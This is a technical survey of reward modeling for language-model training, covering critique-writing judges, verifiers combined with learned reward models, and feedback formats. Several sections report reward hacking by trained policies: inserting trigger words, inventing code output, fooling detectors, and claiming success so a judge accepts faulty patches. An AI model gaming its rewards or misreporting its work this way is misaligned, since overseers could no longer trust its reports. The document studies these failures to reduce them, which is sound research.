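By 2025, the usual way to train a critique-writing judge was to have it compare two responses and reward it whenever its verdict matched the human one. This reward doesn't depend on the critique's content, and a judge that guesses is right half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with the reasons people gave for their preferences. Among correct verdicts, the critique missed the main human arguments 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In mathematics, by contrast, they found that models very rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning, because a numerical answer is much harder to guess.

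Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, showed how much a critique's reasons can matter in training. They compared two critique-writing models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks. The models scored 74.1% and 74.7% on one of these, HelpSteer3, a collection of human comparisons with written reasons. But when their verdicts were correct, their reasons did not match the reference explanation 40% of the time for Qwen and 59% for RRM. When each model supplied the reward for training the same policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM collapsed.

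A simple calculation suggests that RRM's wrong reasons were more than lucky guesses. If a judge finds the decisive fault in a fraction $q$ of pairs and guesses on the rest, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1+q}{2},\qquad \text{share of correct verdicts that are guesses}=\frac{1-q}{1+q}$$

At about 75% accuracy, $q$ is about one half, so a third of the correct verdicts would be guesses. Qwen's 40% is close to that, but RRM's 59% is far above it. RRM was probably relying on superficial features, such as formatting, that happen to be more common in the better response. Guesses only add noise to the reward, but a policy can learn to produce these features without improving its answers.

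Lai and colleagues found that the quality of the trained policy correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of pairs for which the reward model gave both a correct verdict and a reason matching the reference explanation. The correlation with accuracy alone was 0.22 to 0.38. They tested only a handful of reward models. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also judged whether other explanations matched them, which may be why its own reasons appeared to be wrong in only 2% to 6% of its correct verdicts.

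In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead used reasons written by people. They split each human explanation into separate points and counted how many of those points a model included among its five main reasons. The best models included only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini included almost 50% fewer of the human points.

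Rewarding only the verdict can make the reasons worse. In the same study, it lowered the share of human points recovered from 25% to 21%. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, as if the model had chosen a winner first and found reasons afterward. In *R-Align*, rewarding only the verdict raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40% to 47%.

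Three studies published in 2026 therefore rewarded both the verdict and the reasons. *EnGRICH*, the most recent, uses the 12,000 human critiques to teach a helper model which points a sound critique of a given pair should cover. The helper marks each point as matched, missing or misstated, and a critique with a correct verdict earns a bonus proportional to

$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

where $m$, $u$ and $e$ count the three kinds of mark. With four points, of which the critique matches two, misses one and misstates one, $q$ is 0.57. The helper also writes such lists for 48,000 further pairs that come with a preferred response but no critique, so a small number of human critiques can guide training on much more data.

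| Measure | Reward for verdicts only | Reward for verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues: accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| Correct verdicts with wrong reasons | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Trained policy, average of eight tests | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues: accuracy on RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Human points recovered | 21% | 37% |
| Trained policy, creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |
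| Li and colleagues: accuracy on seven benchmarks | 67.4% | 70.3% |
| Trained policy, checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83.7% | 87.1% |

Better reasons improved the trained policies in all three studies, even though the reward model's accuracy hardly changed in the first. In the third, 100 steps of training with the verdict-only judge lowered the policy's IFEval score from 84.8% to 83.7%, while training with the other judge raised it. These results compare one kind of critique model with another, so we can't tell from them whether either would correct the errors of a direct score.

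### Invented faults, missed faults and idle explanations

In one test case from Wang, Liu and colleagues, o3-mini's critique made several typical errors. A user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. Response A exceeds the limit and never names the product. Response B keeps to the limit, under the heading "Under 100 Characters", but leaves out playing in advance. Human experts and o3-mini both preferred B. But o3-mini's critique praised B for the heading and criticised A for not mentioning a character count, which the user had never asked for. It missed that A was too long and didn't name the product.

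The verdict is right, but a policy trained on such verdicts could earn reward by adding the heading to advertisements of any length. Similarly, the policy described earlier learned to claim that it had followed instructions. o3, the stronger model, compared the actual lengths with the limit and identified the missing name.

When a judge scores one output at a time, missed faults are probably more dangerous than invented ones, because missed faults make the judge overrate bad outputs, while invented faults make it underrate good ones. This difference disappears when the judge compares two responses, because a fault invented in one favors the other.

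Developers have begun to train models not to invent faults. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics system in which a second model penalises a checker for reporting defects that don't exist. The *EnGRICH* formula penalises a critique for misstating one of the listed points, but not for inventing a fault about anything else.

A critique can also be accurate without affecting the score. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded reasons but not verdicts, their model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons. Critique-out-loud models could have a similar fault. They base the score on both the output and the critique, so training may make them ignore the critique. A developer could test for this by swapping in a critique of a different output and checking whether the score changes.

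### Why a critique and a score can fail together

A model that critiques an output has the same information as a model that scores it directly: the prompt, the output and whatever it learned in training. Writing the critique gives it more computation but no new evidence. The extra computation is enough to fix an error like the one in the streaming bundle example, where the model could do the arithmetic but its direct score didn't reflect it. If the model learned a false historical date in training and the output repeats it, the critique will probably miss the error and the direct score will probably be too high.

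Evidence on ability fits this explanation. Liu, Xu and colleagues report that a model's skill at judging solutions is closely related to its skill at solving problems, especially in mathematics and code. A critique is therefore least reliable on problems the base model can't solve, and a direct score from the same base may well fail there too. Biases that reward models inherit from their base could also affect both, since a model that favours answers about freedom can easily write a critique that praises them. Kohli's judges also made more correlated errors when they reasoned before answering, though that experiment did not compare a judge's reasoned verdicts with its own direct ones.

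A critique from another source can add information, but the source has to be good. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) trained reward models on comparisons accompanied by critiques from other models. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on reasoning tasks from 54.5% to 75.0%. Critiques from a small Llama 2 chat model lowered it to 43.1% and lowered accuracy on safety questions from 60.0% to 38.8%. The Llama 2 critiques affected a 35-billion-parameter base much less. Its reasoning accuracy rose from 71.8% to 73.9%, and its safety accuracy fell by one point.

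GPT-4 Turbo's critiques could have helped because of the model's greater knowledge rather than the written format, in which case its direct scores might have helped as much. Only a test that keeps the same judge and changes the format could separate these two explanations.

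## How do verifiers err, and does joining one to a reward model help?

In the main experiments on mathematics and software, combining a verifier with a reward model beat the stronger of the two alone by about 1 to 9 points. A verifier uses evidence that a critique lacks, such as a reference answer or the result of running a program, so its errors have different causes from a reward model's. But most of the gain seems to come from ranking responses that receive the same verdict from the verifier. The combinations do much less to stop training from rewarding wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

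### Rejected correct answers and accepted wrong ones

A verifier makes a *false negative* error when it rejects a correct answer and a *false positive* error when it accepts a wrong one. If accepted answers earn 1 and rejected answers earn 0, the reward errors are −1 and +1. In a false negative example from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), a checker that only compares text rejects $\frac{1}{e^2}-\frac{1}{6}$ when the reference answer is the equivalent $\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}$. Unit tests can produce false positives because they are always incomplete.

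*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, measured both kinds of error on 750 responses, produced by three language models that each answered the same 250 mathematics problems with hard-to-check answers. The reward model in the comparison, AceMath-7B-RM, gives scores with no fixed upper limit, so the team counted a response as accepted if its score reached a chosen threshold.

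| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based check | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Best rule-based check | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Model-based verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

With the threshold at 7, the reward model accepts fewer correct answers than the best rule-based check does and still accepts 18% of the wrong ones, so it isn't just a more lenient version of the check. The check probably does better on ordinary mathematics than it did here, because half of the benchmark's problems were chosen for answer formats that tend to cause false negatives.

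These opposite tendencies do not prove that the errors are uncorrelated. The published accuracies imply that about 386 of the 750 responses were correct. The best check rejected about 122 of these and the reward model at the low threshold rejected about 32, so both could have rejected anywhere from 0 to 32 of the same responses. The correlation between the two signals' errors is 0.17 if that overlap is 0 and 0.41 if it is 32. It is positive in both cases because both signals understate the difference between correct and wrong answers. The check scores some correct answers too low, and the reward model scores many wrong answers too high.

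Overrated answers matter most for reward hacking. On this sample, the check rejected all of the roughly 169 wrong answers that the reward model accepted at the low threshold. It had no false positives among about 364 wrong answers, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8%, and training would steer the policy toward any wrong answers the check accepts.

Simple rules for combining the two verdicts each keep one signal's weakness. Requiring both signals to accept a response excludes the wrong answers but also rejects between 32% and 40% of the correct ones. Requiring only one to accept it recovers most of the correct answers but also accepts 46% of the wrong ones.

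### Ranking responses within each verdict

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), uses the verifier to sort responses into two groups and the reward model to rank the responses within each group. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards. Each response gets an *advantage*

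$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all responses to that prompt. A positive advantage makes a response more probable and a negative one makes it less so. If the verifier accepts or rejects every response to a prompt, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

HERO first converts each reward-model score $s$ into a position $z$ between 0 and 1 among the responses with the same verdict:

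$$z=\frac{s-\min s}{\max s-\min s+\epsilon},\qquad
\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha z & \text{if the verifier rejects}\\ 1-\beta+2\beta z & \text{if the verifier accepts}\end{cases}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ limit the reward model's influence, and the team set both to 0.05 for problems with easily checked answers. Rejected responses then earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Here is the calculation for four responses with invented scores:

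| Response | Verdict | Reward-model score | HERO reward | Advantage | Advantage with verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the expected format | Accept | 4 | 0.95 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Correct, in an unexpected format | Reject | 7 | 0.05 | −0.46 | −0.58 |
| Wrong because of one slip | Reject | 5 | 0.01 | −0.56 | −0.58 |
| Wrong throughout | Reject | 2 | −0.05 | −0.70 | −0.58 |

The third response has $z=(5-2)/(7-2)=0.6$, so its reward is $-0.05+0.1\times0.6=0.01$. The first response is alone in its group, so its $z$ is 0 and it gets the minimum reward for an accepted response.

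HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward-model scores vary widely. In standard GRPO, multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by the same weight has no effect, because dividing by the rewards' standard deviation cancels the weight. The weight therefore has to apply to the advantages, or the algorithm has to omit that division.

The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model from Alibaba, on 2,000 problems at a time. Before this training, it averaged 48.2% on four tests whose answers are easy to check and 47.1% on two whose answers are hard to check.

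| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 56.4 | 58.3 | **62.0** |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | **66.3** |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 47.4 | **56.8** |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | **56.5** |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 56.1 | **58.8** |
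| Mixed | Hard to verify | 54.0 | 58.9 | **64.1** |

HERO had the best average in every row. It did the same with a second, weaker base model, beating the better single signal by 2 to 6 points. The largest gain in the table, 9.2 points over the verifier alone, depends heavily on one test of 250 problems, where HERO scored 73.2% and the verifier 61.0%. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the hard-to-verify tests by comparing each answer with a reference, so grading errors could also affect the result.

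A better verifier alone could have produced part of this gain. With a 7-billion-parameter language model as the only verifier, the policy scored 62.5% on the hard-to-verify tests, compared with 57.1% for the rule-based check and 66.3% for HERO.

Adding the verifier's verdict to the reward-model score in a plain weighted blend worked about as well as using the verifier alone. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verdict, the blends scored between 60.2% and 61.4% on the test where HERO reached 73.2%. One likely reason is that the verdict and the score are on different scales. Without rescaling, an equal blend gives a reward of 4.5 to a wrong answer with a score of 9, but only 2.5 to a correct answer with a score of 4. HERO's limits prevent such a reversal.

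Training on the reward model alone led to severe reward hacking on hard-to-verify problems. The average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard test, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and effectively zero by step 150. When the training problems were mixed, accuracy reached about 80% before also collapsing. When they were easily verified, the reward rose more slowly and accuracy did not collapse. The reward-model scores in the table must come from before the collapse, since they include a MATH500 score of 79.6% for the policy trained on hard-to-verify problems. The table therefore understates how much safer the combined reward is over a long run.

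### Errors the gate cannot correct

In HERO, a response that the verifier rejects can never earn more than one it accepts. This protects against the reward model's worst errors but leaves the verifier's own errors in place. In the four-response example, the correct answer in an unexpected format had the highest reward-model score, yet training made it less probable. The reward model only reduced the penalty from −0.58 to −0.46.

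False positives are more dangerous. Suppose the verifier also accepts the response with one slip, and the reward model correctly ranks it below the other accepted response. The flawed response still earns 0.95, and its advantage is +0.90, so training reinforces it almost as strongly as the correct one. This changes only if nearly every response passes. If the verifier accepts all four, the one with the lowest reward-model score gets a clearly negative advantage. The reward model can therefore start to correct a false positive once it has become common, but does little before then.

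The gate doesn't protect against reward model errors when the verifier gives every response the same verdict. In standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation then rescales even a spread of 0.1 to a standard deviation of 1, so the value of $\alpha$ makes almost no difference. On a problem too hard for the policy, or one whose answer the verifier can't parse, the reward model alone determines what the policy learns. This may be why HERO gained only about 2 points over the better single signal when Qwen was trained on hard-to-verify problems.

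The same property probably also explains much of HERO's benefit. In another test, Tao and colleagues gave all accepted responses the same reward and ranked only the rejected ones. This alone raised the score on hard-to-verify problems from 62.2% to 68.4%. The ranking could have helped by favouring correct answers that the verifier had rejected, or by favouring better attempts at problems that no response had solved. Only the first would mean that the reward model was correcting the verifier's errors. Counting the correct answers among the highest-ranked rejected responses would help to distinguish these explanations.

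### Tests and a learned judge for software

A second comparison comes from software engineering, where unit tests are the verifier. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. An AI agent has to write a *patch* for each issue, which is a code change meant to fix it. The team sampled 26 patches per issue and tried to select a correct one. One signal was the number of tests a patch passed, using tests written by another trained agent. The other was a learned judge's estimate of the probability that the patch was correct, based on the agent's whole record of work, including its stated thoughts.

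| Method of selection | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 34.4% |
| Judge alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Tests, with the judge's score added | 49.8% |
| The same, after removing patches the judge ranked low | 51.0% |
| Perfect selection | 64.4% |

Adding the judge's score to the test score resolved 7.3 points more issues than using the tests alone. The judge's score lies between 0 and 1 and the test score is a whole number, so the judge's score can only break ties between patches with the same test score. Breaking ties accounts for 6.1 of the 7.3 points. On most issues, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones, so ties were common.

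The remaining 1.2 points, or about six issues, came from letting the judge exclude patches before the tests ranked them. Jain and colleagues attribute this to *toxic* tests, which pass incorrect patches and fail correct ones. Such tests were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests for some issues. This is the experiment's clearest case of one signal correcting the other's mistakes, but the effect is so small that it could be due to chance.

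When the judge accepted one incorrect patch, it gave most attention to passages where the agent wrote that the fix worked. Giving the judge only the patch lowered the selection score from 42.8% to 37.6%. This drop doesn't prove that the judge was relying only on the agent's claims, because the agent's record also contains useful evidence, such as command output. But a policy trained on the judge alone could learn to claim success more often.

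Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, used both signals during reinforcement learning. Their judge's score, between 0 and 1, is added to 1 if the patch passes the tests, to 0 if it fails and to −0.5 if the agent doesn't finish. On SWE-bench Verified, training with both signals resolved 54.8% of issues, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The combination also did best on four other benchmarks:

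| Benchmark | Judge alone | Tests alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 20.4 | 20.0 | **22.4** |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.0 | 33.3 | **35.7** |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 18.8 | 18.5 | **20.0** |
| Terminal Bench | 31.3 | 30.0 | **32.5** |

This reward is a weaker gate than HERO's. A failing patch with a judge score of 0.95 gets 0.95, while a passing patch with a judge score of 0.05 gets 1.05. The judge can't put the failing patch ahead, but it can almost erase the difference between the two. This helps when the tests are wrong, but when the judge is wrong it weakens a correct signal from the tests.

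The judge is also not fully independent of the tests, because Shum and colleagues trained it on agents' work that they had labelled as successful or unsuccessful by running unit tests. If tests in general reward some bad habit, the judge will learn to reward it too. An odd test that affects only one issue should matter less, because the judge learned from thousands of issues. Tao and colleagues' reward model learned from mathematics problems with checkable answers, so it too partly reproduces a verifier's judgments, with some smoothing.

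A judge can select well and still harm training. Shum and colleagues compared two early judges that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training went smoothly with the first but collapsed with the second. The second was worse at separating successful from unsuccessful attempts across the whole range, and its scores predicted the probability of success poorly. Selection depends only on which attempt ranks first, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt. In a later comparison, a policy trained with a poorly calibrated judge resolved 12.0% of issues on SWE-bench Live, compared with 20.4% for one trained with the good judge.

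### Laboratories' reasons for mixing rewards

The researchers at Meta and Alibaba give two main reasons for adding a learned reward to a verifier. First, verifiers make mistakes. Tao and colleagues emphasise correct answers that fail a format check, while Shum and colleagues point to unit tests that are too specific or unrelated to the issue. Second, a pass-or-fail reward can't distinguish between two passes or two failures. Both teams keep the verifier because training on the learned reward alone was less reliable. It collapsed on some mathematics data and improved more slowly in the later stages on software.

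Not every laboratory combines verifiers with reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes training software agents with rewards from compilation and unit tests. Its stated reasons are that these rewards need no human annotation and directly reflect whether the code works. Shum and colleagues also list Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 as models whose training relied on running code.

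The NVIDIA team has the agent attempt each issue 64 times, which also makes it less common for every attempt to get the same verdict. If a policy solves an issue 5% of the time, all attempts fail in 66% of groups of 8, and the verifier gives no signal. With groups of 64, this happens in only 4% of groups. A developer who wants a learned reward only to make the signal less sparse could run more attempts instead, though more attempts won't correct a faulty test.

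### Random and systematic errors

Whether a verifier's errors need correcting depends on whether the policy can learn to cause them. Plesner and colleagues first tested errors that it can't learn. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, with three unit tests per problem, and sometimes reversed every test result for all the responses to a prompt. They drew the reversals afresh each time a prompt came up. With reversal probability $p$, the expected advantage of a response is

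$$(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A$$

At $p=0.2$, the policy still gets 60% of the correct signal on average, in the right direction. The measured loss was less than one point at every rate up to 20%, although the uncertainty range at 20% includes a loss of almost three points. At 30%, the loss was about two points.

The pattern of errors affected the final score even when the error rate was the same. With 10% of results reversed, the score was 88.3% when whole groups flipped together and 85.2% when test results flipped individually, compared with 88.4% for clean training. Individual flips change the ranking of responses to a prompt. Each comparison rests on only a few runs.

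Replacing the tests with a language model that predicted their results produced less predictable errors. A 30-billion-parameter judge led to a final score of 86.9%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4% early in training and fell to 65.2%, while the reward the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. Each judge was used in only one training run, so the decline could have other causes, but it looks like reward hacking.

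Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately built such errors into a verifier. They call an error *systematic* when it depends on the prompt and the response, for example when a verifier accepts any response containing a certain word. They trained policies to add and subtract decimal numbers, and training with an error-free verifier raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

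| Error in the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Accuracy stops rising early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops rising early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

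False negatives mostly delayed improvement because the policy could learn to avoid them. Even when the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other policy, OLMo, fooled the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. A policy can't avoid false negatives if the verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of problems.

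The two trigger words had different effects because the policy learned different behaviour along with each. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and mostly still showed its working. A policy rewarded for "python" began to write code and then invented the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the average *true* advantage of responses containing a trigger, meaning the advantage a perfect verifier would have given them. Common triggers with a negative average tended to cause collapse, while those with a positive average mostly led to a plateau.

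The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict how good the trained policies were. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but the trained policies were worse. The policies seem to have learned from the one-sided errors to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The figures from Tao and colleagues' 750 responses are therefore a weak guide to what would happen in training, even for a check with no observed false positives.

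A model learns a verifier's errors more easily when they recur across prompts. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the false-positive rate fixed. Wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted responses before training. After training, they made up 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer and 16.0% when all the problems shared one.

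The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so when the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem, the model becomes more likely to give that answer on others, and when the verifier rejects it, less likely. This effect disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model. They also compared repairing the shared error with repairing the same number of scattered errors. Repairing the shared error left the model 38 points more accurate at one learning rate, but only 8 points more accurate at the rate a developer would probably have chosen. The effect also varied with the random seed, and nobody has yet measured it in a full-sized language model.

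If it does hold for larger models, a reward model's false positives are probably more dangerous than those of a rule-based check. A bias toward confident prose or a certain layout can be exploited on almost every prompt, whereas a gap in one program's unit tests can be exploited only on that program. But some verifier errors also affect many prompts, such as a flaw in the code that extracts the final answer. None of the three studies of verifier errors combined its faulty verifier with a reward model. HERO's ranking might help a policy that has stalled because the verifier accepts everything, since the reward model would then supply the only signal. It would be less likely to prevent a collapse, because training reinforces the accepted wrong answers as they spread.

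### Penalties for known tricks

A developer who has already seen a trick can write a second check for it. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions. Their policies were supposed to reason in a marked section and then answer. Some announced the answer in that section without reasoning, and others put their reasoning outside it. The combined reward is

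$$R=R_{\text{correct}}-0.5\,P_{\text{answer}}-0.3\,P_{\text{structure}}$$

The first penalty applies when the reasoning section closely resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is", according to a model that measures similarity of meaning. The second applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

The penalties had mixed results. The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 questions from a familiar set and 200 from a different one. For Qwen, the penalties reduced the rate of these tricks from 23% to 5% on the familiar set and from 45% to 20% on the other. For Llama, the rate fell from 11% to 6% on the familiar set but rose from 32% to 36% on the other, where accuracy also fell from 20% to 15%. With samples this small, the differences for Llama could be due to chance. The researchers also counted tricks using the same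 similarity score and word limit as the penalties, so a policy that learned to evade both would appear to have stopped using the tricks.

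## Does learning from several kinds of human feedback at once reduce reward error?

In simulated tasks, learning from several kinds of feedback at once often reduces reward error, but much of the improvement comes from having more feedback in total. Averaging separate reward models has often done no better than using the best one alone. The simulated judges in these experiments shared no biases, so the results don't cover errors caused by shared biases, which averaging can't remove. Tests on language models have combined only two formats at a time.

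A program can't check most of what people want from a language model, so a developer can't always use a verifier to limit the reward model. The developer can instead combine human judgments, either by training one reward model on all of them or by training one model per format and combining the scores.

### One model for every kind of judgment

To train a single model on ratings, comparisons and other feedback, a developer needs a common account of how each judgment depends on the reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one for robots. They treat every judgment as a noisy choice from a set of options $\mathcal C$. If $\psi(c)$ is the behaviour that option $c$ stands for, a person picks $c$ with probability

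$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{\exp\big(\kappa\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C}\exp\big(\kappa\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

The rationality coefficient $\kappa$ (the paper's $\beta$) measures how reliably people choose the better option. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never make a mistake.

In a pairwise comparison, the set contains two outputs, and with $\kappa=1$ the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. In a demonstration, the set contains everything the person could have shown the robot. Someone who switches the robot off has chosen stopping over letting it continue. An instruction such as "avoid the rug" stands for all the routes that miss it. Written critiques fit less easily, because there is no clear limit to what a critic could have written. Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing the set of options wrongly can make the inferred reward worse.

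If the judgments are independent once the reward is fixed, their probabilities multiply:

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid r)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(c_i\mid r)$$

Each judgment has its own set of options and its own $\kappa_i$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the formats' training losses add together, and a format with a higher $\kappa$ has more influence.

### Shared mistakes and misjudged noise

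Judgments are independent if a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake more likely in another. Suppose one of two summaries is better by one point, and a developer has no idea which. With $\kappa=1$, each judgment in favour of the long summary multiplies the odds that it is the better one by $e\approx2.7$. If a comparison, a pair of ratings and a critique all favour it, the odds reach $e^3\approx20$, or 95% confidence. But if all three came from one annotator who had misread the post, they amount to a single piece of evidence, and the confidence should be only 73%. If annotators share a bias $b$ in every format, such as a liking for long summaries, more feedback only increases confidence in $r^*+b$.

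Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of different pieces of feedback on the condition that they are independent, and they point to one way this condition can fail. People often choose which kind of feedback to give, and someone who hits the off switch instead of gently correcting the robot has probably seen something serious. Multiplying the probabilities leaves out the information in that choice.

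The developer must also supply a $\kappa$ for each format, and earlier work often used 1 for all of them. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when this value is wrong. Simulated people gave feedback on routes through small grids of coloured squares. When their feedback was very noisy, assuming $\kappa=1$ produced much worse rewards than estimating $\kappa$ from data. Setting $\kappa$ too low did much less harm than setting it too high.

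Overestimating $\kappa$ makes an ordinary mistake count as strong evidence against the true reward. If a person picks an option that is $\Delta$ points worse than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most $e^{-\kappa\Delta}$. In the two-summary example, suppose three comparisons with $\kappa=1$ correctly favour the faithful summary, and one judgment in a noisier format favours the other. If the noisier format's true $\kappa$ is $0.5$, the log-odds are $3-0.5=2.5$, and the correct probability that the faithful summary is better is 92%. If the developer assumes $\kappa=5$ for that format, the one wrong judgment outweighs the three correct ones, so the log-odds become $3-5=-2$ and the probability falls to 12%.

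Ghosal and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ by asking for feedback on rewards they already knew. The estimate helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, but not when they overestimated how well their actions would turn out. Even when it helped, a learner with an exact model of the bias often did much better. The coefficient $\kappa$ describes how often people err but not in which direction, so no value of it can correct a general preference for long summaries.

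In a further study, seven people gave demonstrations through deliberately awkward controls. Estimating $\kappa$ improved the rewards learned from these demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. For language models, a developer could estimate each format's $\kappa$ from trusted labels.

Some developers set the balance between formats by hand. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a reward model for images on preferences and written critiques, with a fixed weight of 0.7 on the critique loss. GPT-5 wrote the critiques to match existing scores. Such critiques may help the model learn what the scores mean, but they are unlikely to correct a wrong score.

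### Scores without a common scale

Training a separate model for each format avoids the joint probability model, but the developer then has to put the scores on a common scale. Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, which leaves a free constant for each prompt. A comparison model can therefore score all the answers to one prompt around 9 and all the answers to another around −4 and still fit its data perfectly. This does no harm as long as training only compares outputs for the same prompt. It can matter when a developer rescales the scores to average them with another model's, as in this invented example:

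| Output | Comparison model | Ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, output A | 10 | 2 |
| Prompt 1, output B | 8 | 3 |
| Prompt 2, output C | −3 | 4 |
| Prompt 2, output D | −5 | 3 |

The models rank the outputs for prompt 1 differently, and which output wins depends only on how their scores are scaled. A plain average favours A by 6 to 5.5, because the comparison model has the larger gap. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over all four outputs favours B. The comparison model's standard deviation is 6.6, mostly because of the arbitrary difference between prompts, so A's two-point lead under that model shrinks to 0.3, while B's one-point lead under the ratings model grows to 1.4. Standardising within each prompt produces a tie, because with only two outputs every gap becomes the same size.

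Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA also point out that a score of 4 from their ratings model means "perfectly helpful" on any prompt, so a developer can discard training data that scores below a fixed threshold. A comparison model's score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

More consistent judges also produce larger reward gaps, because a comparison model converts higher win rates into larger gaps. A plain average therefore gives these judges more influence. This helps if they are consistent because they are accurate, but hurts if they consistently prefer long answers.

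### Six simulated formats

The widest test of averaging is by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They used ten control tasks, most of them simulated robots learning to run, walk or swim, with a known true reward for each. They generated six kinds of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- pairwise comparisons
- demonstrations by an expert policy
- corrections, which replace a stretch of behaviour with a better one
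- descriptions, which score a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

Each dataset covered 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups for the last two kinds. No format was best in every task, but descriptions usually did well, and demonstrations did best for the swimming robot.

The researchers then averaged the six reward models. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the policy trained on the averaged reward matched the best single-format policy. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average single-format policy and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to models with higher estimated certainty also had limitations, which the researchers suspect came partly from poor calibration of those estimates.

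A preliminary experiment in HalfCheetah suggests that averages fail partly because they give a poor format the same weight as the others. After the researchers standardised the scores with a running mean and standard deviation, every combination without corrections beat each of its component formats. Corrections were the weakest format, and adding them lowered the results. The same can happen whenever equally weighted signals differ in how noisy they are.

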